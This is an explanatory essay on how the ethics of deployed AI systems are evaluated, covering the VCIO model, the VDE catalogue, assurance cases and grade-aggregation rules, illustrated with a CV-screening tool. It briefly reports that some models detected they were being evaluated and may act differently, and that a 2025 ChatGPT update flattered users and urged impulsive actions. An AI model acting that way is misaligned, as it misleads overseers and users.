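# Observable indicators for evaluating the ethical performance of deployed AI systems

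## What can be observed about the ethics of an AI system in use

Evaluating the ethics of an AI system means establishing whether it meets moral demands such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. This matters most for systems already in use. Employers, welfare offices and hospitals rely on AI to sort, flag and advise, and the people affected can rarely inspect how these systems work. An observer can examine only a system's outputs, its effects on people, and what its makers and operators document. These are indirect evidence of qualities such as fairness and accountability, so any judgement of a system's ethics is an inference.

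Suppose an employer buys a tool that screens CVs. In one month, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs. The tool scores each CV, passes the high scorers to recruiters and rejects the rest, though a recruiter can overrule it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats employment as a high-risk area. Most of its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

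### Why fairness has to be inferred

Height can be measured directly, but social scientists have to infer socioeconomic status from income, education or occupation, and each of these proxies relies on an assumption that may be wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) places fairness in the same category as socioeconomic status and adds that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what fairness is. Two careful measurements of fairness can therefore disagree because they measure different things.

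Different analyses of the same data led to opposite verdicts on COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant in the US criminal justice system will reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute. Journalists at ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false positives (people rated high risk who did not go on to reoffend) fell unevenly by race. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which standard the tool should meet.

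An ethical requirement is a demand that follows from a value or principle and applies to a system. For the CV tool, one might be that it must not disadvantage women without justification. A count can show that women fare worse, but someone has to judge whether a reason, such as a licence that the job legally requires, excuses the difference, and defend that judgement.

Most published guidance did not set requirements that anyone could check. In *From Principles to Practice* (2020), the AI Ethics Impact Group, a team of researchers led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reported that there were well over a hundred AI ethics guidelines. The group found that nearly all of them named similar values, but that it remained unclear how organisations should put those values into effect. Developers faced uncertainty and worried about new red tape. Oversight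 bodies and watchdogs had nothing they could measure, which made the guidelines hard to enforce. Policymakers did not know how to word a rule that would protect citizens without holding back innovation.

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, ask how a developer can implement justice and what would justify a claim to have done so. These questions are hard partly because the field is young. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, find that AI, unlike medicine, lacks professional norms, mechanisms of legal accountability and proven methods for turning principles into practice. Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, conclude from earlier studies that AI ethics guidelines seem to have had little effect on what companies do.

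The 2020 group's answer was the VCIO model, which breaks a value down into criteria, then indicators, then observables that someone can check. The gap has not closed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 workshops on monitoring still complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

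### The system, its provider and its deployer

A deployed system is an AI system in real use, together with the organisation and procedures around it. When an employer uses the CV tool on real applicants, the deployed system includes the software, the cut-off score the employer has chosen, the recruiters who see the results, the instructions they follow and the time they have for each file. The definition is this broad because, according to the AI Ethics Impact Group, an AI system's effect on society depends on the goals behind it and its place in an organisation as well as on data and algorithms. Transparency, for instance, requires the developer to provide a model that can be explained and the organisation using it to have staff who explain its decisions.

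The AI Act calls these two parties the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in private, non-professional activity. The vendor of the CV tool is its provider, and the employer is its deployer. A firm that builds a screening tool for its own recruitment is both. The applicants have the most at stake but are neither providers nor deployers.

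The provider also specifies an intended purpose, for example in its instructions for use and sales material, but deployers do not always keep to it. A deployer may use a tool sold for ranking sales staff to rank warehouse workers. The provider's test results, even if sound, then describe a different use from the actual one.

### Why a good test result can expire

Providers commonly test a system before release. Rao and colleagues consider these tests valuable but also list their limits. Most tests take place in controlled settings. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so running a test set once reveals only some of what the system may do. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times.

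Real use differs from test sets. In medicine, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), the questions people ask a system often differ dramatically from academic ones, and both clinicians and the public keep changing how they phrase their questions as they get used to a model.

The conditions in which a system is used also change. Kemell and colleagues distinguish data drift, a gradual change in the system's inputs, from concept drift, a change in what the system is trying to predict. If applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, that is data drift. If the sales job moves from the shop floor to video calls, different people may succeed in it, which is concept drift. In both cases, the software's rankings would get worse, but it would show no error messages.

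Updates can also change a system's conduct. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An evaluation of ChatGPT's conduct from 24 April would have been out of date within days. Keeping a list of releases does not fully solve this problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one agent in operation, found that performance also shifted outside the recorded releases.

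Human operators can also change how a system performs. Recruiters who come to trust the CV tool's scores will overrule them less often, and if the vendor later retrains the tool on the recruiters' decisions, its earlier scores will have influenced the training data. Vadlamani and colleagues point to feedback loops between people and AI as one way biases grow after release.

Amsterdam found that Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation, behaved differently in use than in testing. Early tests showed ethnic bias, so the city corrected the model. It also brought in academics and consultants, chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. Biases still appeared when the city piloted the system on real applications, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.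 Some disadvantaged women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the project's page at the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

The pilot was itself a test, but on live cases. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats evaluation before and after deployment as a continuum. At later stages, evaluators find uses nobody planned for and biases that no earlier test would have revealed.

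### Outputs, impacts and records

Output evidence is what a system can be observed to decide, say or do. If the CV tool passes 300 of the 1,000 men and 210 of the 1,000 women, its selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women. Anyone who has the decisions and knows the applicants' sex can calculate these rates in minutes, and can repeat the calculation next month to see whether the gap has changed. The rates do not explain the gap or show what happened to the 790 women the tool rejected.

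Impact evidence consists of observations of what happens to people or the environment because of the system's use. For a hiring tool, it would cover how long rejected applicants took to find other work, what that work paid, and whether some gave up looking. This evidence is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to get. The employer loses contact with applicants after rejecting them, and many things besides the tool affect their careers.

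The same difficulty arises with systems that write text. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that to judge the real effect of a false statement, an evaluator has to know whether readers noticed it, believed it, corrected it or carried it into later decisions. Companies often use feedback buttons and incident logs to find this out, but these signals arrive late. They are also prone to survivorship bias, because they come from people who are still around to give them. They miss, for example, an applicant who never learned that a machine had rejected her.

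A governance record is a document or log that shows how people build, run, check and correct a system. One example is the employer's override log, which lists each case in which a recruiter reversed the tool's decision. A real example is Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government website. It records that the algorithm used 15 data points, that an employee checked its results and that the city had analysed it for bias. This information is useful, but a reader could not have predicted the pilot's outcome from it.

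Records also need careful interpretation. Suppose the override log shows that recruiters reversed 15 of the tool's 1,490 rejections, or about 1%. The tool may nearly always be right, or the recruiters may hardly ever open a rejected file. Readers cannot tell which unless the log also shows how many rejections someone reviewed. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so the crash reports that US regulators collect do not show which fleet is safer unless they are adjusted for how far and in what conditions each fleet drove.

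Evaluators need evidence about a system's outputs even if they can get evidence about its impact. Martin and colleagues describe a hiring system that filters out an applicant because of gender, when the applicant had already lost interest in the job. The decision is wrong even though it affects no one's career, and only the output shows it. Conversely, a tool with perfectly equal selection rates could do serious damage in a town where every large employer uses it and the same people are rejected everywhere.

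### Judging the system and judging the process

An evaluator can set requirements for the system itself, such as that its selection rates not differ without justification, or for the process around it. The process covers how people designed the system, who answers for it, and what they do when it goes wrong. Output evidence mostly helps in judging the system, and governance records mostly help in judging the process. An override log helps with both, since it shows where the tool erred and whether anyone was monitoring it.

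The AI Ethics Impact Group sees merit in both approaches. Demands on the system are easier to verify, so buyers can compare products and regulators can enforce rules. Demands on the process better account for how people and organisations shape what an AI system does, and for cases where the right interpretation of a value is controversial or depends on the setting. Zhu and colleagues are more critical of the first approach, arguing that researchers have focused too narrowly on proving ethical properties of the product mathematically. They say nobody can fully specify in advance what an autonomous system should and should not do, so the process has to include monitoring after release.

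However, an organisation can do well on a process check while its system produces unequal results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains sensible sample questions for such a check. An assessor asks an organisation's leaders who monitors the system and what would make them shut it down, and asks those who deploy it how they determine who benefits and who is harmed. An employer could answer every question well, with a named monitor, an ethics committee and a written shutdown rule, and still pass 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women.

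The 2020 group had this danger in mind when it warned that a pure process perspective may invite "fig leaf behaviour" by vendors, especially large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. It also objected that process checks tend to move ethically sensitive decisions into internal committees that outsiders often cannot see into, and that such checks rely on good intentions, which a regulator cannot take for granted. It concluded that the two approaches should be combined. Checking the system alone would also be insufficient, because equal selection rates in March are little evidence of who would notice if an update made them unequal in April.

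How far the two can balance each other depends on the value being evaluated. Twelve of the group's fourteen sample questions on accountability concern the organisation rather than the technology, including its contracts, its insurance, whether it has an ombudsperson and whether staff can admit mistakes. Someone evaluating accountability therefore has little to examine except the process, where measures adopted only for show are hardest to detect.

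## How a value is broken down into things that can be checked

An evaluator can't observe the CV tool's transparency directly, but can check whether the vendor documented where its training data came from. Deciding what that documentation shows about transparency takes a good deal of judgement. The VCIO model, which the AI Ethics Impact Group published in 2020, splits this judgement into four layers so that people can inspect and dispute each part.

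A value is a general concern that should guide what people do, such as transparency or justice. A criterion defines what would fulfil or violate the value. Evaluators usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they look for signs. In the model, these signs are called indicators and are worded as questions, and the possible answers are called observables. Most criteria need several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria.

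In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) turned the model into a full catalogue of questions, known as VDE SPEC 90012. They define an observable as a quantity that someone can observe or measure, but nearly all the observables in their catalogue are short descriptions, each with a grade from A (best) to G (worst). The CV tool's selection rate for women, 21 per cent, is therefore a measurement but not yet an observable as the catalogue uses the term. Someone would first have to decide which grade to give 21 per cent when the rate for men is 30 per cent.

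### Who fills in the layers

The 2020 group called its sample indicators a work in progress and proposed that European standards committees bring in industry, academia and civil society to complete them. Regulators would then rank the values for each type of use, for example by negotiating with everyone affected.

A narrower group produced the 2022 catalogue. Its initiators worked for Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum. Hauschke and Hildebrandt list 17 experts as the project group. Nine came from BASF, Siemens or SAP, and the rest from universities, research institutes, the testing company TÜV Süd and the think tank iRights.Lab. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or other body that speaks for the people AI systems judge. VDE's procedure does not require all interested parties to take part, and VDE published no draft beforehand. The questions may still be good, but companies that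 build or use AI had a large part in choosing them.

### Why no layer follows from the one above

According to the AI Ethics Impact Group, a value does not logically imply its criteria, and the criteria do not logically imply their indicators. People have to argue for each layer, and each step from value to indicator involves a new ethical choice, which scientific and technical knowledge should inform. Who takes part in these choices therefore matters more than it would if each layer followed logically from the one above.

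The word "justice" does not determine how a hiring tool should be checked. One person may hold that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances, and another that the tool should pass men and women at the same rate. Both readings are defensible. Someone who chooses equal rates must then decide whether to count the applicants the tool passes or the ones recruiters finally invite, and how large a gap should lower the tool's grade.

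The idea goes back to the philosopher Christoph Hubig, whom the University of Stuttgart credits with the measuring model behind the group's work. The group names his 2016 paper on "indicator politics" as the foundation of VCIO and retells his example of a lake. Everyone agrees that the lake should be managed sustainably and that this requires good water quality. People who drink from the lake judge quality by whether the water is fit to drink, while fishers judge it by whether the water sustains the food chain that the fish depend on. Phosphate is an indicator for both, but a low level is better for the drinkers than for the fish. Both sides could therefore accept an accurate phosphate measurement and still disagree about whether the water quality is good.

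People who drink from a lake and people who fish in it would agree that bad phosphorus pollution is harmful, and would disagree only about lower levels. According to *Indicator*, a page on river pollution from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, too much phosphorus makes algae and water plants grow excessively. When they die, their decay uses up oxygen, which harms fish and can kill them. Better science can narrow the disagreement over lower levels, but someone still has to choose whose interest sets the target.

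Privacy and fairness conflict over whether an employer using the CV tool should record applicants' sex. Recording less protects privacy, but without the record nobody can calculate the selection rates needed to check fairness. The 2020 group accepts that such conflicts will occur and that someone must rank the values, either a regulator for a whole field of use or users according to their own preferences. As one test, it suggests asking which choice leaves more room for action later. An employer that records applicants' sex can delete the entries next year, but one that never recorded it cannot check last year's rejections. This favours recording, although nobody can undo a leak of an applicant's data either.

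### The value hierarchy

Engineers had already faced this problem outside AI. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) restates his 2013 value hierarchy, a tool for turning values into instructions for designers. Its three basic levels are values, norms and design requirements. A norm spells out what respecting a value means in a particular context, and a design requirement makes the norm specific enough for designers to follow. The 2020 group cites his 2013 paper alongside Hubig's when explaining indicator politics.

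*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a Delft Design for Values Institute report on a lecture, uses hen housing as an example. The value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirements for meeting it include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. An inspector can check these figures with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and many people who accept both the value and the norm would reject that number.

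Designers can also work up the hierarchy, asking what a requirement is for to find a norm or value that nobody had spelled out. The hierarchy can also be used to locate disagreements. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the disagreement would be at the middle level, because both sides valued fairness and could read the same data but held different norms for a fair score.

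Sometimes people disagree at a higher level, about what the value means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and shows how each would affect the design of a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after some time. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and can change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, designers must first establish what those norms are and then build them into the app. The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the three-level diagram for having no separate level for choosing a conception. VCIO has none either. Its criteria must both define the value and specify what fulfils it, so a reader may not notice that someone chose between conceptions.

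Lecture attendees asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that his method does not cover that question. A VCIO rating has the same limit, since a vendor can document a CV-screening tool very well without anyone asking whether software should reject job applicants. The 2020 group dealt with this separately by classifying uses by risk and ruling out AI in the highest risk class.

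### One branch, from transparency to a grade

The VDE catalogue has five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Transparency has four criteria: documentation of data sets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access to the system and its records. The criterion on data sets has two indicators. The first, T1.1, reads: "Is the data's origin documented?" Hauschke and Hildebrandt recommend answering it with a datasheet, which is a structured description of a data set. They provide five answers for the seven letters.

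| Grade | What the documentation of the data's origin contains |
|---|---|
| A | A structured datasheet with detailed information on who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it |
| B | A structured datasheet on these points, but with incomplete information |
| C | Some information on these points, with gaps and without a structured datasheet |
| D | Only general information about the origin |
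| E, F | No answer assigned |
| G | No documentation |

Suppose the vendor trained the CV tool on 40,000 old job applications from three client companies. The vendor earns an A if a datasheet lists the companies, how they gathered the applications, and what the vendor removed or relabelled. It earns a C if it has only scattered notes on these points, and a D if it has only a line reading "client data, 2015 to 2024". Two assessors with the same file would probably agree on the grade, which is an advantage over asking them whether the tool is transparent.

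The T1.1 grade would still be an A if managers at all three companies had spent those years favouring men, because the indicator covers only whether a record exists and how detailed it is. T1.2 is closer to the problem because it covers whether someone analysed the data for possible bias and for proxies, which are details such as a career break that can stand in for sex. But this grade, too, depends on how complete and well structured the analysis is, regardless of the findings.

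The same question had different answers in 2020, and neither set could have been deduced from the question. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's sample table, the top answer required comprehensive logs of all training and operating data, with version control to trace changes. A vendor with perfect logs and no datasheet would have received the top rating in 2020 but could get no better than a C in 2022. The later catalogue puts logging under accountability instead. For a system in use, the change lost something, because the 2020 answer covered the data the tool processes every day as well as its training data.

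### What kind of evidence the catalogue calls for

The catalogue has 53 indicators under 15 criteria. Sorting them by what an assessor would have to examine gives the following picture.

| Value | Indicators | On documents, access or processes | On a property or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Accountability | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Privacy | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 12 | 10 | 2 |
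| Reliability | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 45 | 8 |

A few indicators could be classified either way. The one on failure mitigation, for instance, is about a strategy, but its answers are technical features such as backup mechanisms. Reclassifying these indicators would not change the overall result that more than four-fifths of the catalogue concerns what an organisation has written down, whom it lets in and which procedures it follows.

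Six of the eight exceptions cover how explainable the system is, how much effort users need to understand it, whether its decision parameters can be viewed and changed, how anonymous its data is, whether anyone could extract personal data from it, and whether it copes with changing conditions. The other two cover renewable electricity and electronic waste. Even for these eight, an assessor may end up reading documents. For example, to earn an A on the extraction of personal data, a vendor must justify its approach in a report. Users' effort could be measured in an experiment with real recruiters, but the catalogue prescribes no test.

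Only the indicator on renewable electricity uses a numerical scale. Data centres used in development must draw at least 99 per cent of their power from renewable sources for a B, and must also be climate positive for an A. Less than 20 per cent earns a G. The 2020 model had a separate value for the environment, but the 2022 catalogue does not, so this indicator counts towards a vendor's fairness grade, as do working conditions in its supply chain.

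Selection rates do not affect the rating on the fairness metrics indicator, F1.5, which covers whether the organisation has measures in place to track fairness. To get an A, the organisation must have several measures that fit its own definition of fairness throughout the system's life. It must also have developed them with the target group and marginalised users, and must document them publicly. An employer that did all of this would keep its A whatever the results, even if the selection rate for women fell to 10 per cent.

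One indicator in the 2020 sample, on bias in training data, was more demanding than its 2022 counterpart, F1.6, because it required a result. To get the top answer, a system had to ensure demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) as well as equality of odds and of opportunities, which compare how a system treats people with the same actual outcome. F1.6 instead grades how thoroughly someone analysed and documented the bias.

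One reason for this emphasis may be timing. The 2020 group designed its label so that a system could be rated before anyone used it, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt describe products that a buyer might compare. At that stage, an evaluator can check documents but has no decisions about real applicants to count. One indicator does cover monitoring of systems that keep learning, and another covers testing during operation, but both record only whether these checks take place, not what they find. An evaluator who applied the catalogue to a deployed CV tool would therefore get a thorough account of how the vendor and employer work, but almost no output or impact evidence.

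### Adding principles

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand criticize VCIO for a different reason. They argue that the step from value to criterion is too long, because a value describes a state worth having but does not specify what anyone should do. Their VPCIO model, published in 2025, inserts principles, which are norms of action, between values and criteria. For the value of justice, for example, one principle is that a developer must not discriminate.

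VPCIO has three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Two levels of principles lie between these values and the criteria. Higher-level principles, such as human rights and the prevention of harm, are about as abstract as the values. Lower-level principles, such as respect for autonomy or non-discrimination, are usually more specific to a context. A principle can serve two values, as transparency serves both understanding and justice, and a higher-level principle can connect directly to a criterion. The model does not specify whether values come before higher-level principles, since moral theories disagree about whether the good or the right comes first.

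The paper gives three reasons for adding principles to the model. Principles guide action, so they can link an abstract value to a concrete criterion. Existing AI ethics guidelines consist mostly of principles, so a model that includes principles can draw on those guidelines. Many guidelines also share the same principles, which gives the model a basis that people with different views may accept.

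Martin and colleagues adopt the catalogue's criterion on data-set documentation, and T1.1 remains the same question about the data's origin. The branch leading to it is now longer and runs from understanding to explicability, transparency, the documentation of data sets and finally T1.1. Martin and colleagues also adopt all the catalogue's criteria for accountability and privacy, and those for reliability with small changes. Accountability, privacy and reliability, like transparency, now count as principles rather than values, so a label with one letter per value would show three letters and no separate grade for privacy.

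The new criteria make more of a difference. The team developed the model for a robot that searches for radioactive hazards, and added criteria on uncertainty in detection, privacy in physical spaces and whether the system enhances human decision-making. One indicator is whether the system encourages its user to make decisions. For the top answer, the robot must give its operator all the relevant information, must not push one option, and must make its suggestions as easy to reject as to accept. An assessor could test this by watching operators at work, which most of the VDE catalogue doesn't allow. The team also tried parts of the model on a face-swapping app, and says that the model is incomplete and needs adapting to each use.

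Martin and colleagues write that adding principles closes the gap between values and practice, but their own examples suggest that it divides the gap into smaller ones. They go from the principle of misuse awareness to the criterion "avoidance of misuse", which nearly restates it. They go from the principle of enhancing autonomy to three criteria: enhancing decision-making, physical capabilities, and creativity and individuality. These are sensible, but the principle is also compatible with others, such as freedom from surveillance or the ability to refuse. The same holds for van de Poel's norms, which similarly sit between values and requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, describes the move between the levels of his hierarchy as translation rather than deduction.

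Adding a step between a value and a checkable question is useful even though it only narrows the gap between them. A developer who reads "justice" and then "has someone analysed the training data for bias?" has to guess how the two are connected. With "non-discrimination" in between, the developer can see which duty the question serves, and a critic can accept the duty but reject the question. The extra step also requires more choices about what belongs where. The team notes that justice could also count as a principle, and that "understanding" is not a classical ethical value.

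VPCIO does better against another objection. Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, criticize VCIO for taking its values from a review of publications with unclear parameters. They also object that users set their own minimum levels. Martin and colleagues at least identify a source for VPCIO's values and principles, a comparison of ethics guidelines, international conventions and laws in which they found near consensus. That agreement is partly verbal, since documents can all endorse justice but mean different things by it. It is also incomplete. Many of the documents treat well-being, one of the three values, as an obligation, but the team found that the AI Act does not seem to.

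### The Joint Specification

While researchers revised the layers, standards bodies tried to merge the competing catalogues. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced Joint Specification V1.0. It combines VDE SPEC 90012, IEEE's certification programme CertifAIEd and the framework of the organisation Positive AI. The French research institute IRT SystemX was the fourth partner.

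The Joint Specification grades a system on six principles instead of passing or failing it: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and the good of society and the environment. These closely match six of the seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines from an EU expert group. The seventh was accountability. In the VDE catalogue, accountability is a value with 11 indicators, and human oversight is one of its three criteria. The Joint Specification moves oversight to the top layer and gives accountability no heading of its own. It also returns the environment, which VDE had placed under fairness, to the top layer.

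The partners contributed the text to IEEE's P8000 working group, which was to turn it into a standard, and invited others to help develop a certification label from it. According to the announcement, MISSION KI, a German national initiative, drew on the specification in developing its own quality and testing standards for AI. This record is modest compared with the IEEE Standards Association's prediction that the specification would become the "cornerstone" of trustworthy AI in practice, but it shows that later schemes adopt VCIO's questions and grades more readily than its choice of values.

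### Assurance cases

In all these models, a committee decides in advance what counts as evidence for what. An assurance case is an alternative written afresh for each system. It is a structured document that states a claim about the system in a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence supports them. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long written such documents, called safety cases.

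For the CV tool, the main claim might be that the tool, as this employer uses it to fill sales jobs, does not disadvantage women without justification. Three smaller claims could support it:

- Selection rates for men and women differ by no more than a stated margin, or a genuine requirement of the job explains the rest.
- Recruiters look at enough rejected files to find mistaken rejections, and they correct them.
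- The employer would notice within a month if an update widened the gap.

The monthly selection rates would be evidence for the first claim. The override log and a count of the files recruiters had opened would help assess the second. The employer could test the third by feeding the monitoring system artificial data with a wider gap and seeing whether anyone reported it. The author would then have to explain why these three claims together establish the main one, and list the assumptions, such as that the employer knows the sex of nearly all applicants.

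Here a good grade for having metrics cannot conceal the gap of nine percentage points. The gap contradicts the first claim unless it falls within the stated margin or the employer gives a reason for it, which a critic can challenge. The step from evidence to value is still a judgement, as Hubig would expect, but it is written down. In a VCIO catalogue, the corresponding judgement was made years earlier, and the person reading the grade may never learn the arguments for it.

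The catalogue is better for comparing many systems. A buyer considering ten CV tools can compare their grades for T1.1 in a few minutes, whereas ten assurance cases would take days to read and would differ in their claims and assumptions. The organisation seeking approval also usually writes the assurance case, which gives it a strong incentive to choose claims it can support and leave out awkward evidence. With a fixed catalogue, all vendors at least face the same questions, including some they would rather avoid.

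A datasheet that earned an A on T1.1 could serve as evidence in an assurance case, whose author would have to state which claim it supports. The datasheet would support the claim that an investigator could trace where the CV tool's training data came from, but not the claim that the tool treats women fairly.

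## How grades become a rating, and when the rating is good enough

An assessor who completes the whole VDE catalogue assigns up to 53 letter grades, one for each indicator. Few buyers would read them all, and a regulator would struggle to base a rule on them. The label that the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed in 2020, modelled on the energy-efficiency label, shows only one letter per value. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the indicator grades into that letter, and the same grades can produce an A under one rule and an F under another. Someone also has to decide which letter is good enough for a given use.

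### The case against averaging

The group compared two ways of combining grades. Schools average them, so a D in one maths test and a B in another make a C. In water quality ratings, a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. The group recommended this second method, which it calls minimum requirements. To earn a given letter for a value, a system must reach a set grade on each indicator under that value.

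The group's reason is that every indicator is a necessary condition for an ethical system, so meeting one cannot make up for failing another. If a company finds bias in its system and does nothing about it, the effect is the same as if it had never checked, but an average would still give it credit for checking.

This argument is convincing for checking and correcting bias, because checking for bias is useful mainly as a step towards correcting it. It is weaker for indicators that have little to do with each other. If the vendor of the CV tool documents its training data badly but explains the tool's scores well, applicants still benefit from the explanations. The group partly concedes this in a footnote, where it notes that indicators can also amplify or compensate for each other, or have "killer" effects.

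The group also warns that once a system has a B for a value, its provider has little reason to improve any single indicator further, because the label would not show the improvement. It suggests adding a "+" to the letter when a certain number of indicators have higher grades.

Setting minimum requirements also takes a lot of work, because someone has to specify the grade each indicator must reach for every letter of the rating. The group expected this to require extensive negotiation among everyone involved and did not set the thresholds itself. The simplest rule is to use the lowest indicator grade as the rating, but negotiated requirements could be less strict. For example, an A for transparency might require an A on some indicators and only a B on others.

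### Averages with exceptions

Two years later, Hauschke and Hildebrandt chose averaging for VDE SPEC 90012, with some exceptions. Each letter has a penalty score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. Most indicators affect the result only through the average, but anchor indicators can decide a whole criterion. A negative anchor is a necessary condition for meeting the criterion, and a positive anchor is a sufficient one. The assessor takes three steps:

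1. If a negative anchor has a G, the criterion gets a G and the calculation ends. With an F or better, the anchor counts like any other indicator.
2. If a positive anchor has an A, the criterion gets an A. With a B or worse, it also counts like any other indicator.
3. If no anchor has decided the matter, the assessor averages the scores, rounds the average to "the next integer" and converts it back into a letter.

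The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to get a letter for the value. All criteria count equally at this stage, and there are no anchors.

The phrase "the next integer" is ambiguous. In one of the specification's examples, an A and a B average 0.5, which becomes 1, a B. That fits both rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, and always rounding up.

Under the specification, an assessor can skip certain indicators that do not apply, such as privacy questions about a system that collects no personal data. If two indicators are alternative ways to achieve the same aim, the better grade counts. If a system has several parts, such as three data sets with different documentation, each indicator gets the lowest grade that any part receives. Good and bad grades on different indicators can still offset each other.

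### One criterion under different rules

Suppose one criterion for the CV tool is that the employer can find and correct mistaken rejections, and this criterion has five indicators. Recruiters can reverse any rejection, the software logs every reversal, and all recruiters have had training, so the first three indicators each get an A. The fourth gets a B because a named manager is responsible for the process but has no deputy. The fifth is whether anyone regularly reads rejected files, and it gets an F because someone read a handful in the first week and nobody has read any since.

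The scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5, which average 1.2. That is a B with ordinary rounding and a C if rounded up. If the lowest grade decides, the criterion gets an F. If nobody had ever opened a rejected file, the fifth grade would be a G and the average 1.4, which is still a B or a C, depending on the rounding.

| Rule | Grades A, A, A, B, F | Grades A, A, A, B, G |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade decides | F | G |
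| Average, ordinary rounding | B | B |
| Average, always rounded up | C | C |
| Average, fifth indicator is a negative anchor | B or C | G |
| Average, an indicator with an A is a positive anchor | A | A |
| Average, with both of these anchors | A | G |

The lowest grade is the fairest summary here, because the other four arrangements depend on the one that received it. Averaging the grades would credit the employer for those four anyway. For example, if nobody reads the rejected files, recruiters' power to reverse a rejection does little for applicants, and the log will be nearly empty.

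Making the fifth indicator a negative anchor solves the problem only when that indicator is graded G. An employer could raise the indicator from G to F by reading a handful of files once, and this would raise the grade for the whole criterion from G to B or C. An employer looking for an easy improvement would do this, and applicants would hardly notice.

A positive anchor is even riskier, because one good answer can cancel all the bad ones. This is reasonable if the anchor is sufficient on its own, for example if an independent recruiter rereads every rejected file. But if the catalogue treated recruiters' training as a positive anchor, the employer would get an A for correcting mistakes even though it never looks for them.

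Skipping an indicator can have a similar effect. If the employer persuaded the assessor that the fifth question did not apply, the other four grades would average 0.25, which rounds to an A under ordinary rounding. Deciding which questions apply can therefore influence the result as much as grading the answers.

### How a bad grade disappears

The label shows one grade for each value, so the criterion's grade is averaged again, this time with the grades of the other criteria under the same value. In the VDE catalogue, accountability has three criteria. Suppose the invented criterion, with its B, were one of them and the other two had As. If A counts as 0 and B as 1, the average would be 0.33, which rounds to 0 with ordinary rounding. The label would then show an A for accountability, although nobody reads rejected files.

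If the fifth indicator were a negative anchor with a G, the three criteria would have scores of 6, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, so accountability would get a C. A buyer would see this middling grade even though the employer had failed a condition that the specification defines as necessary for one of the three criteria.

Averaging in two rounds also gives indicators unequal weights. Under fairness, the VDE catalogue has seven indicators on fairness during development, two on working conditions and three on the environment, and each group makes up a third of the fairness grade. If the assessor skips nothing and no anchor decides the grade, the indicator on renewable electricity for the data centre has a weight of one ninth, more than twice the one twenty-first given to the indicator on fairness metrics. Hauschke and Hildebrandt state that all criteria have the same significance, but an indicator's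 weight depends partly on how many others are in its group.

Martin and colleagues ask whether a failed negative anchor should also lower the ratings at the levels above its criterion. Their example is an invented grade for R1.6, the VDE indicator on protecting a system against attacks throughout its life. They argue that a robot used in radiological emergencies may need at least a C, which requires defined protective measures and a defined interface through which people can get information about them. In the example, the measures are only partly defined, so the robot gets a D.

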